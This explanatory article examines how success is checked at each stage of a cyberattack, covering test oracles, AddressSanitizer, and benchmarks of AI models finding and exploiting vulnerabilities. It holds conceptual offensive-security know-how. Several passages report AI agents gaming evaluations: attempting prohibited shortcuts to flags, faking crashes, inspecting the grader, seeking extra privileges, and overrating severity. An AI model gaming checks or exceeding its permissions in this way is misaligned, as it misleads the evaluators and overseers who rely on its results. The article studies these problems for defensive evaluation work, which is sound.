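# Which stages of a cyberattack have automatic success checks

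## The stages of an attack and what counts as a success check

A cyberattack is an attempt to use a computer system in ways its owner has not permitted, such as reading or altering its files, taking over its machines or stopping them from working. An attack on an organisation usually takes several steps. For example, an intruder who wants a company's customer database has to learn which machines the company runs, get onto one of them, work across the network to the machine that holds the database, and copy the data out before anyone intervenes. Security specialists therefore describe attacks in stages, and defenders plan around them because blocking one stage is often enough to stop the attack.

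The stages also differ in how easily a person or a program can tell that an attempt has worked. The operating system can record a crash as soon as a malformed file causes one, but no log entry shows that an intruder has spent a month inside a network unnoticed. This difference matters more now that AI systems do much of this work by trial and error, which depends on recognising which attempts succeeded.

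### Seven stages

In reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target, such as the names of employees, the software the organisation uses and the machines it exposes to the internet. Initial access is the first entry into the network, for example with a stolen password, through a deceptive email or through a flaw in an exposed machine. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things they have no permission to do. Finding one is a separate stage, and so is building an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to achieve some effect, such as running the attacker's code. In lateral movement, the attacker spreads from one compromised machine to others in the same network, because the machine that is easiest to enter rarely holds what the attacker came for. Stealth, or staying unnoticed, has no fixed place in the sequence because the attacker has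 to maintain it throughout. The last stage is the objective, which may be to copy, alter or destroy data, or to lock it and demand payment.

Attackers often find a vulnerability and build an exploit before initial access, and they can do both on a private copy of software that the target also runs. Many attacks skip both steps and gain access another way, such as by guessing a password.

This list draws on two older schemes. One is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven ordered phases. The first is reconnaissance. In the second, weaponization, the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a PDF. Delivery brings it to the target, exploitation runs the attacker's code, and installation leaves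 a lasting backdoor. In the command and control phase, the backdoor contacts a server that the attacker controls. The last phase, "actions on objectives", also includes lateral movement.

Hutchins and colleagues adapted the kill chain from American military doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Their intrusion version has no counterpart to the last step, in which the military looks at what the strike did. This is understandable in a model for defenders, who mainly want to know where they can break the chain. Yet in the same paper they describe persistent attackers as adjusting their operations according to whether each attempt succeeded or failed. To do that, attackers need a success check, which is the missing "assess" step.

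ATT&CK, the other scheme, is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It sorts behaviour into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how). The October 2026 release contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In April 2026, MITRE split the older "Defense Evasion" tactic into Stealth, which covers looking like normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the defenders' tools. The two schemes line up with the seven stages roughly as follows.

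| Stage | Cyber Kill Chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control |
| Finding a vulnerability | No phase of its own | Resource Development, in part |
| Building an exploit | Weaponization | Resource Development, in part |
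| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| Staying unnoticed | No phase of its own | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Reaching the objective | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

Other sources divide an attack differently. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) merges the two schemes into seven steps and puts the search for vulnerabilities under weaponization. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in attack and defence, uses three phases: before exploitation; initial access and execution; and after exploitation. Microsoft mentions a "unified kill chain" from 2017 with 18 phases.

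Real attackers don't keep to any of these orders either. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the ATT&CK tactics as unordered and says that a single intrusion may not include them all, because the attacker's goals change during it. The training company Infosec Institute says in *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK® Framework* that attackers can skip some tactics and that they return to others several times. An intruder who reaches a new machine does a small reconnaissance again from there. The stages are therefore best read as kinds of work, each with its own aim, and it makes sense to ask how anyone would know that the attacker had achieved each aim.

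### What a success check is

A success check is a procedure that determines, without human judgment, whether an attempt achieved its aim. Software testers have needed something similar for decades and call it an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some records. An attacker's success check has the same form and similar problems, but it determines whether an attack worked rather than whether a program behaved acceptably.

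Barr and colleagues define a good oracle by comparing it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. A check is sound if every success it reports is real, and an unsound check produces false positives. A check is complete if it reports every real success, and an incomplete one produces false negatives. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and the ground truth is available only in trivial cases. An error rate for a check therefore usually comes from comparing its verdicts with another imperfect standard, often a careful person's judgment.

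Much depends on what information the check requires. Some checks rely only on facts that hold for nearly all programs, such as that a program should not write outside its own memory. Barr and colleagues call these implicit oracles. Sanitizers, which stop a program when it makes a forbidden memory access, are one example. Even here context matters, since a tool built to provoke crashes is working properly when it crashes something. Other checks depend on what the designers intended. For example, no general fact about programs determines whether one customer of a web shop should be able to open another's invoice, and the designers may never have written the rule down.

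Making a success check stricter usually means that it accepts fewer false findings but misses more real ones. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk on how the security company XBOW checks its AI agents' findings, Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that reports a flaw exposing any file on a server. A lenient check requires a request that returns one standard system file, while a strict check requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file's contents. The strict check misses more real flaws, presumably those that the agent can demonstrate but cannot turn into a general tool. The lenient check accepts more mistakes, such as one described in the talk, where an agent that could run commands to confirm its own finding made a quoting error, read the password file of the machine it was running on, and took this as proof.

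The effort each check takes matters because anyone searching for vulnerabilities has to run it on thousands of attempts. A program that compares two strings takes almost no time to run. Where no success check exists, a person has to read each result, which takes a lot of work. Barr and colleagues split the human effort of testing into writing checks and judging outcomes.

The result of a check can also come too late to be useful. An attacker learns whether reconnaissance was good only by acting on it, perhaps weeks later. Late results are also vague. Suppose an attack has seven steps that must all succeed, and each independently has an 80% chance of succeeding. The whole attack then succeeds about 21% of the time (0.8^7). A check on the final objective alone would report failure the other 79% of the time without showing which step to fix.

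Repeating an attempt requires an action that returns the system to its initial state, so that one attempt does not affect the next. In their formal treatment, Barr and colleagues call this action a reliable reset. Repetition can also make up for a noisy check. If a check is right more than half the time on a given case, running it enough times and taking the majority result gives any desired level of confidence. This works only when the errors are random from run to run, so repetition does not help if a check misreads the same log entry in the same way every time.

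Dolan-Gavitt sorts XBOW's checks by whether they need the cooperation of the target's owner and whether a person has to set them up by hand. A flag, a secret string placed where only a successful attacker could read it, needs the owner's cooperation because somebody has to plant it. Checking whether a web browser ends up at an address it should never have reached requires no cooperation.

A check may also accept an attempt that meets its stated condition without doing what the check was meant to test. An AI agent that tries many approaches is likely to find the easiest one, which may well avoid the hacking altogether. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every frontier model it examined had sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts to a flag. This behaviour can make a test overstate what a model can do. A long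 random flag is nearly impossible to guess, but it proves only that the agent obtained the string, so somebody has to check separately whether the agent took the intended route.

Checkability means how accurate, cheap, fast, repeatable and hard to game the available success check is. It does not reduce to a single number. For example, a flag is a cheap, fast and accurate check, but the target's owner has to plant the string. A human expert can judge success without one but may take a day over each case.

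### Lab checks and field checks

The same stage can have an excellent success check in a test and a poor one in a real attack. A lab check is available to someone who controls the target, and a field check is available to an attacker who doesn't.

A tester who owns a mail server can check whether an exploit against it works by putting a flag in a file that only the administrator may read, running the exploit, and comparing what comes back with the flag. She can read the server's logs to see how far a failed attempt got. Then she can restore the server from a saved copy and try again as many times as she likes without disrupting anyone.

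An attacker facing a real company's mail server has none of this. The usual sign of success is that the attacker's program, once running, connects to a server the attacker controls, as in the command and control phase of the kill chain. A connection is fairly strong evidence that delivery, exploitation and installation all worked. A missing connection is much harder to interpret. The company may have fixed the flaw, run a different version of the software or filtered out the message, or the server may have crashed. The exploit may even have worked while a firewall blocked the outgoing connection, in which case the field check has returned a false negative.

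A connection can also mislead the attacker, because defenders have reason to interfere with the attacker's checks. In their kill chain paper, Hutchins and colleagues list deception among the defences for each phase, including redirecting the attacker's control traffic and setting up honeypots, which are decoy systems made to look valuable. An intruder who steals data from a honeypot has a false positive that the defender created deliberately. Trying again also carries a risk. Hutchins and colleagues treat every repetition by an attacker as a liability, because defenders can more easily recognise tools and addresses that have been used before.

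An attacker who obtains a copy of a widely sold program can work on it in a lab, as a tester would, and use all the same checks while looking for vulnerabilities and building exploits. These checks help only where the copy resembles the target. An attacker has no such copy of a company's private web service, and can't use one to check whether that company's security staff are watching.

Conversely, a laboratory experiment may rely on something close to a field check. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) studies an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines for practising and measuring attacks. A validator compares each command's output, error messages and visible side effects with a success criterion, then determines whether the agent continues, retries or stops. According to the paper, an outcome the validator accepts has not necessarily been independently verified.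 The range has no active defender, so the results cover planning and execution but do not show how the agent would fare against people trying to stop it.

### Rare flaws and the cost of false alarms

Of these properties, the false positive rate deserves the closest look. Because vulnerabilities are rare, it affects the search for them much more than one might expect.

Suppose a large program has 10,000 places in its code where a certain kind of flaw could sit, and 10 of them are truly vulnerable. A judge, human or machine, inspects them all. It catches 95% of the real flaws and wrongly flags only 5% of the sound places, which sounds like good work. It correctly reports 9.5 flaws on average. But there are 9,990 sound places, and 5% of those is 499.5. The judge hands over about 509 reports, and the share of them that are real is

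9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9%.

The reports will contain more than fifty false alarms for each real flaw. Changing one rate at a time shows what makes this ratio so high.

| Real flaws caught | Sound places wrongly flagged | Reports | Share of reports that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 509 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 510 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 109 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 10 or 11 | 90% |

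Making the judge catch every real flaw hardly improves it. Cutting its false-positive rate from one in twenty to one in ten thousand, however, turns a useless list into one where about nine in ten entries are genuine. If a reviewer needs half an hour per report, finding each real flaw takes about 27 hours with the original list and about 33 minutes with the improved one.

Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He concluded that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real gave far too many false positives, so XBOW had the model supply evidence and used non-AI code to test it. He said this in 2025 and allowed that it might change.

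A noisy finder can also be valuable if a good check follows it. If the 509 reports from the judge with 5% wrong flags go through a second, independent check that accepts every real flaw and only one false alarm in 500, about one false alarm remains alongside the 9.5 real flaws. This matches the bottom row of the table. A mediocre judge combined with such a check therefore does as well as a judge with a 0.01% error rate, provided that the second check is practical to run 509 times and does not repeat the first judge's mistakes.

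The proviso about independence constrains AI systems that check themselves. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) says that language-model agents tend to declare a successful compromise too early, so it adds an auditor, a second agent that writes no code and compares the claimed success with logs and error messages. Separating the two roles surely helps. But the auditor is also a language model, and if both agents misread the same log in the same way, the audit removes few of the false claims of success that matter.

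According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 would ask a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, and mostly got descriptions of flaws that nobody could reproduce. These reports flooded bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and many open-source developers objected. The author attributes the later improvement to agents that can run an attempt, see what happens and revise it.

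A success check can filter an attack agent's reports or help improve the agent's skill. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) examines filtering. Its preregistered experiment removes the agent's verification stage and measures how its reports change, without claiming that the agent becomes better or worse at finding exploits. Filtering makes the output more trustworthy but doesn't change the agent's skill. The check can improve that skill when the verdict goes back to the agent while it works, or to developers training the next model.

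If that is how AI systems get better at attacks, they should improve quickly at finding memory errors and building exploits, where the checks are good, and slowly at stealth, where they are poor. But researchers measure progress with the same checks. In 2025, Guo and colleagues rated the benchmarks for the steps from delivery to command and control as very limited, and Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that existing tests often left out evasion and persistence. Progress at a stage may therefore look slow because AI is bad at it, or because hardly anyone could score it. The question for each stage, and then for the evidence as a whole, is whether AI has improved faster where success is easier to check.

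## Memory-safety bugs and the crash as proof

A memory-safety bug is a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such bugs are common in operating systems and web browsers because much of that software is written in C and C++, which let programs use memory addresses directly, usually without checking that they are valid. For example, a C program can request room for five numbers and then read the tenth. The processor usually fetches whatever is stored at that address, which could be part of someone's password. The same mistake in Python stops the program with an error message.

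A program has made this mistake if it requested a stretch of memory and then used an address outside it. Checking this doesn't require knowing what the program is for, so the check is a clear case of what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle.

In an ordinary run, though, the mistake often goes unnoticed. The operating system allocates memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and the processor raises an error only when a program accesses a page it isn't allowed to use. A read just past the end of an array usually lands on a page the program may use, so the program continues with a wrong value. A dependable success check has to stop the program at the forbidden access, as sanitizers do. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes how one of the best-known sanitizers, developed at Google, works.

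### AddressSanitizer on a toy program

This toy program requests room for five whole numbers and reads the tenth. C counts from zero, so the tenth element is number 9.

```c
int *a = malloc(5 * sizeof(int));
return a[9];
```

Each number takes 4 bytes. If the array starts at address 8,000, it occupies addresses 8,000 to 8,019, and a tenth number would occupy 8,036 to 8,039.

AddressSanitizer has two parts. The first inserts a small check before memory accesses when a developer compiles the program. The second works while the program runs and replaces `malloc` and `free`, the functions a C program uses to request and release memory.

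The replacement for `malloc` reserves more memory than the program requested and leaves an unused band, called a redzone, on each side of the array. It marks these bands, which a correct program would not access, as forbidden, or "poisoned".

The marks are kept in a separate region called shadow memory, which has one byte for every eight bytes of ordinary memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*, and a negative value means that it may use none. These values are enough because `malloc` starts every object at a multiple of eight, so the usable bytes in a group always come first. Finding the right shadow byte takes one division and one addition:

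shadow address = (address ÷ 8, rounded down) + a fixed offset.

The toy array fills two groups of eight bytes and the first half of a third group, so its shadow bytes are 0, 0 and 4, followed by negative values for the redzone. Before a 4-byte read, the inserted check loads the shadow value *k*. If *k* is 0, the read goes ahead. Otherwise the check adds the size of the read to the address's position within its group of eight and stops the program if the sum is greater than *k*.

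| Element read | Addresses | Shadow value *k* | Position + size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 8,012–8,015 | 0 | Not needed | Allowed |
| Fifth | 8,016–8,019 | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Allowed |
| Sixth | 8,020–8,023 | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Stopped |
| Tenth | 8,036–8,039 | Negative | 4 + 4 = 8 | Stopped |

Now suppose the program releases the array with `free` and then reads its first element. This is a use-after-free, which is dangerous because the memory may by then hold something else. The replacement for `free` marks the whole array as forbidden and puts it in a quarantine, a queue that holds 256 megabytes by default. While the array is in the queue, `malloc` will not hand out its memory again, and any read of it encounters a negative shadow value. Serebryany and colleagues found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser in ten months of testing, and 210 of them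 were use-after-frees.

When a check fails, the program prints a report and exits. *AddressSanitizer*, the current documentation from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, includes a sample report. It gives the type of error, the address, the size of the access, and whether it was a read or a write. It then gives the responsible line of source code, the position of the address relative to the nearest object, and the places where the program allocated and freed that object. For the toy program, the report would describe a 4-byte read 16 bytes past the end of a 20-byte region. A script running thousands of inputs needs only the exit code and the first line of the report.

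The check is also relatively fast. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73%, though memory use grew about 3.4-fold. Valgrind, an older tool that detects a somewhat different set of errors, slowed the same programs about 20-fold. Speed matters for fuzzing, the older way of producing crashes, in which a tester runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs.

AddressSanitizer is a testing tool, because a program has to be built with it and the LLVM project advises against using it in software that serves real users. An attacker can still build any open-source program with it and test it on their own machine.

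### What a report proves and what it misses

An AddressSanitizer report is strong, though not quite perfect, proof that this build of the program attempted a forbidden access on this input. Serebryany and colleagues say their tool has no false positives, but they had to fix several kinds first. In one, a program read two separate bytes of a three-byte object, and the compiler merged the two reads into one four-byte read to save time. The merged read ran past the end of the object, so AddressSanitizer reported an error that the programmer had not made. The LLVM project still warns that one additional check, for container types such as C++ vectors, is prone to false positives.

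A report does not prove that an attacker can cause the access. Testers often run a library through a harness, a small program that passes input straight to one of the library's functions. The harness may pass values that no real application would let through, in which case the crash is real but may not affect security. An AI agent that writes its own harness could easily cause a crash by calling a function incorrectly, so someone has to check that data from outside can cause the same crash in a real application.

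A report also doesn't show how severe the bug is or whether anyone can exploit it. Reading one stray byte produces a report, and so does overwriting an address that controls what the program does next, though the second is far more useful to an attacker.

AddressSanitizer also misses some memory errors:

- An access can jump over the redzone. If the toy program read the thousandth element, almost 4,000 bytes past the start of the array, it might land inside another valid object, and the check would allow it.
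- A program that allocates and frees a great deal of memory can push an old object out of the quarantine. A later use of that object may go unnoticed.
- A read or write that starts at an unusual address can be partly inside an object and partly outside. Serebryany and colleagues chose to ignore this rare case because every fix they considered slowed down the common one.
- Redzones lie between objects, so an overflow from one field of an object into the next field of the same object normally passes.
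- Reading memory that the program owns but has never filled touches nothing forbidden. Valgrind detects this error and AddressSanitizer does not.
- Two threads of a program may use the same data at the same time in a harmful order. Serebryany and Vyukov (2013), in *AddressSanitizer/ThreadSanitizer for Linux Kernel and userspace*, present a separate tool for these races.

A larger gap is that a sanitizer examines only the accesses a program makes during the run, so it cannot report a bug until somebody supplies an input that triggers it. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, shows how long this can take. When FFmpeg decodes a frame of H.264 video, it keeps a table recording which slice of the frame each block of pixels belongs to, and it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Real frames have a handful of slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536, so that one slice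 is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its memory. This vulnerability dates from 2010. Testers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years, and a sanitizer would have reported the error immediately, but apparently none of them fed it such a frame.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the FFmpeg vulnerability. The AI company Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and considered it unusually capable at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. An agent running the model gets a program and its source code in an isolated environment, along with a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, sees whether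 the sanitizer reports an error, and repeats. At the end it either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues list four reasons, in rough order of priority, why Anthropic concentrated on memory-safety bugs. Critical software uses languages that permit these bugs. People have audited that software so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test. The bugs are also easy to verify, and Anthropic's researchers know them well. Ease of checking therefore helped determine where Anthropic looked. According to the labels on the company's public list, about two-thirds of the findings with published CVE numbers (entries in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities) are out-of-bounds accesses or uses of freed memory. That proportion reflects what Anthropic searched for as well as what the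 model is good at.

The verification worked very well. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, and all 112 turned out to be real. If the reports are independent, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.6%. In FFmpeg, after several hundred runs costing roughly $10,000, Anthropic had not yet found a false positive. Carlini and colleagues credit AddressSanitizer for this and call it "a perfect crash oracle". Given the caveat about containers in LLVM's documentation, "nearly perfect" would be more accurate.

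Anthropic compares models with a graded version of the crash check. It takes about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed in data. It then grades the model's worst crash on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete control-flow hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program executes next.

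| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The number of crashes a little more than doubled, to about 8.5% of the entry points. More strikingly, Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets, while the earlier models never reached it. A yes-or-no crash check would have shown the increase in crashes but not that ten of them were hijacks. However, the tiers measure only how much control a crash gives, so a tier 5 result in a little-used library may matter less in practice than a tier 1 crash in a widely used server.

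According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the sanitizer's crash check helped mainly by guiding the agent during each run and filtering what it reported, rather than as a training signal. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a successor, Mythos 5.2, was even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

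### From a real bug to a real vulnerability

Some of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe show that a crash doesn't establish how much an attacker can do with a bug. The FFmpeg flaw writes only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Anthropic thinks that turning it into a working exploit would be difficult. Another bug, in software that runs virtual machines for cloud providers, seems much more serious because it lets a customer's machine write into the host's memory, but Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for it. A third, 27 years old, makes OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, write to address zero. This lets anyone on the network crash the computer, and the crash is itself the damage.

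Anthropic therefore follows the check with two reviews. A second Mythos Preview agent assesses whether each reported bug is "real and interesting", which filters out valid but trivial findings. Human contractors then validate the most serious reports before they go to the software's maintainers.

*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a blog post from the Austrian university JKU, makes the general case for requiring a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that runs. If the claimed flaw is imaginary, the demonstration fails and only computing time is wasted.

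Two batches of AI reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, allow a rough test of this argument. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. Three others were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. None of the five was a memory-safety flaw. According to the report's description of its method, "confirmed" meant that the model had reread the source code. That check has the same weakness as the auditor agent in *Automation-Exploit*.

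The second batch came in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. The lead developer reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, a test that triggers the problem. The maintainers judged them as follows.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | May, checked by rereading | November, with reproducers |
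| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

In November, when the reports came with reproducers, 41 of 45 (91%) described a real defect, compared with two of five in May. The share that were vulnerabilities fell from 20% to 11%. The comparison is weak because May had only five findings, Anthropic may have used a different model, and curl had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if running a test shows that a defect exists but not that it matters for security. The lead developer concluded that the November reports were of high quality but far too often labeled things vulnerabilities.

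The share of vulnerabilities that a crash check can catch also depends on the program. curl is written in C, but years of fuzzing and auditing have removed many of its memory errors. By its lead developer's count, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026 at the time of the count. A sanitizer would presumably have missed most of the other 67.

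The wider figures need similar care. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid. That percentage includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the code is not normally reachable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the figure treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. It counts about 1,654 duplicates, which the dashboard counts as valid, and 419 withdrawals. Anthropic calls the percentage only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches, which stood at 629, more reliable, though slower to appear.

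### Severity as a matter of judgment

People use severity ratings to decide which reports to read first. Anthropic said that, in an early count, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates as high or critical. No program can check such a rating, because it depends on who can reach the flaw and what they need beforehand.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company. Echo took 27 findings that had received CVE numbers and compared Claude Mythos's ratings with those from independent scoring and from the maintainers. The model's ratings differed from the others on 14 of the 27 findings and were too high on 13 of those.

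| Severity | Rated by Mythos Preview | Independent scoring and maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

One of the flaws the model rated critical was in Temporal, a server that coordinates long-running tasks. The model described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and Anthropic's dashboard now lists it as low too. For a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, the model's rating was critical, an outside firm's was high and the maintainers' was medium. Since the human assessors also disagreed with each other, the correct rating is partly a matter of opinion.

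These results look much worse than the ones Anthropic published in April. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors who reviewed 198 findings gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and came within one level in 98%. The two sets of results come from different samples and different judges. A contractor works mainly from the report and the code, as the model does, whereas a maintainer knows how people install and use the software. Contractors may also have been swayed by seeing the model's rating.

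The only rating that was too low was for a flaw in jq, a tool for processing data files. It was probably the jq flaw on Anthropic's public list, a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of an object, much as the toy program read past the end of one. AddressSanitizer can confirm that such an overflow is real, but a person still had to determine how severe this one was.

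## Working exploits and how reliable they are

A crash shows only that a bug is real, while a working exploit shows what an attacker could do with it by producing the effect. Suppose a program's account has no permission to open a certain file. If an input makes the program return that file's contents, the input has broken the permission rule, and nobody has to judge from the code whether that was possible.

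This kind of proof works only if no permitted action can produce the same effect. A long random flag rules out guessing, but other shortcuts take more care to rule out. For example, developers test V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, in a small program that also lets scripts read files. If a tester forgets to remove that feature, any script can pass the check by reading the flag, without exploiting anything.

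*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The model received bugs it had found in Firefox and a shell that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser and gives scripts no access to files. To pass, an exploit running in a freshly downloaded copy of the shell on a separate machine had to read a secret file and copy it to a set location. The team had to tighten the checking program several times because the model kept finding ways to pass that did not count as exploits. They also took a finished exploit apart by hand to confirm that it was real.

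This check tests only the final objective, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped one step short from one that never started.

### Grading partial progress

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the work of exploiting a bug into 16 capabilities and checks each one by machine. The targets are 41 bugs that developers had already fixed in V8, which also runs in Microsoft's Edge browser and in many web servers. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

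Lee and Brumley call the 16 capabilities "flags", but each is a yes-or-no mark rather than a planted secret string. The flags fall into five tiers, with tier 1 at the top. Anthropic's crash scale is numbered in the opposite order, with tier 5 as the most severe.

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has to demonstrate | What the check relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | A build that records which lines ran |
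| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the bug | A comparison with the fixed version, or a sanitizer report |
| 3 | 4 | Controlled access to memory inside V8's own sandbox | Random values that change every round |
| 2 | 5 | Access to the program's memory outside that sandbox | Random values and locations |
| 1 | 2 | Control over what the program executes next, and running the attacker's code | A random destination, and a random text that only such code could put in place |

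The checks for the upper three tiers use new challenges each time they run. To test whether an exploit can read memory that should be out of reach, the grading program writes a random number there, gives the exploit its location, and compares the exploit's answer with the number. It does this in three rounds, rearranging memory each time, and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three. The results travel through a separate channel, so an agent can't earn credit by printing the expected answer.

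Those precautions were necessary. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs, they found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address. Such a submission may work once, but it fails when the address changes, and none earned credit. The audit also found 19 serious cases of agents trying to inspect the grading program or gain extra privileges. In an early prototype, an agent could fake a crash by making the program exit with the right error code, so Lee and Brumley disabled that function.

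*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check and a much larger set of targets. It contains 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag that only such code can reach, and it gets no credit for partial progress.

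The flag works for almost any target, but using ExploitBench's upper checks on a different browser engine would require rebuilding them. ExploitBench's top check also wrongly rejects working exploits whose last step runs outside the part of the program that Lee and Brumley monitor.

A flag does not show which route the agent took, so Wang and colleagues add an AI judge that reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. They compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful attempts. The judge running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the experts on all 58, and the one running Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. The Claude judge's two errors were to accept exploits of unrelated bugs. The comparison included 28 such exploits, so its false positive rate was about 7%. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At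 that rate, perhaps five of the successes credited to Mythos Preview would be wrong, too few to change the result much.

### Results from March to September 2026

In the Firefox test, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to look at. It produced two working exploits, while five other Claude models produced none. Anthropic put the cost at about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit.

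A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded 181 times in the same kind of test and had partly succeeded another 29 times by gaining control of a processor register. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, the model made five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes, so it succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts. The 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than different bugs, so the model may have exploited the same few bugs repeatedly.

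Wang and colleagues published their results in May. They gave each model one attempt of up to two hours at each of the 898 tasks, with several standard defences switched off. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended bug | Succeeded again with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
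| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The gap between the first two columns is large. In 90 of its 210 captures, GPT-5.5 ran code through a bug other than the one it had been given. Usually the agent had come across a more useful bug nearby. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned bug as useless and searched for another. A different bug would serve an attacker just as well, so the first column is the better measure of danger. The second is more useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular bug is.

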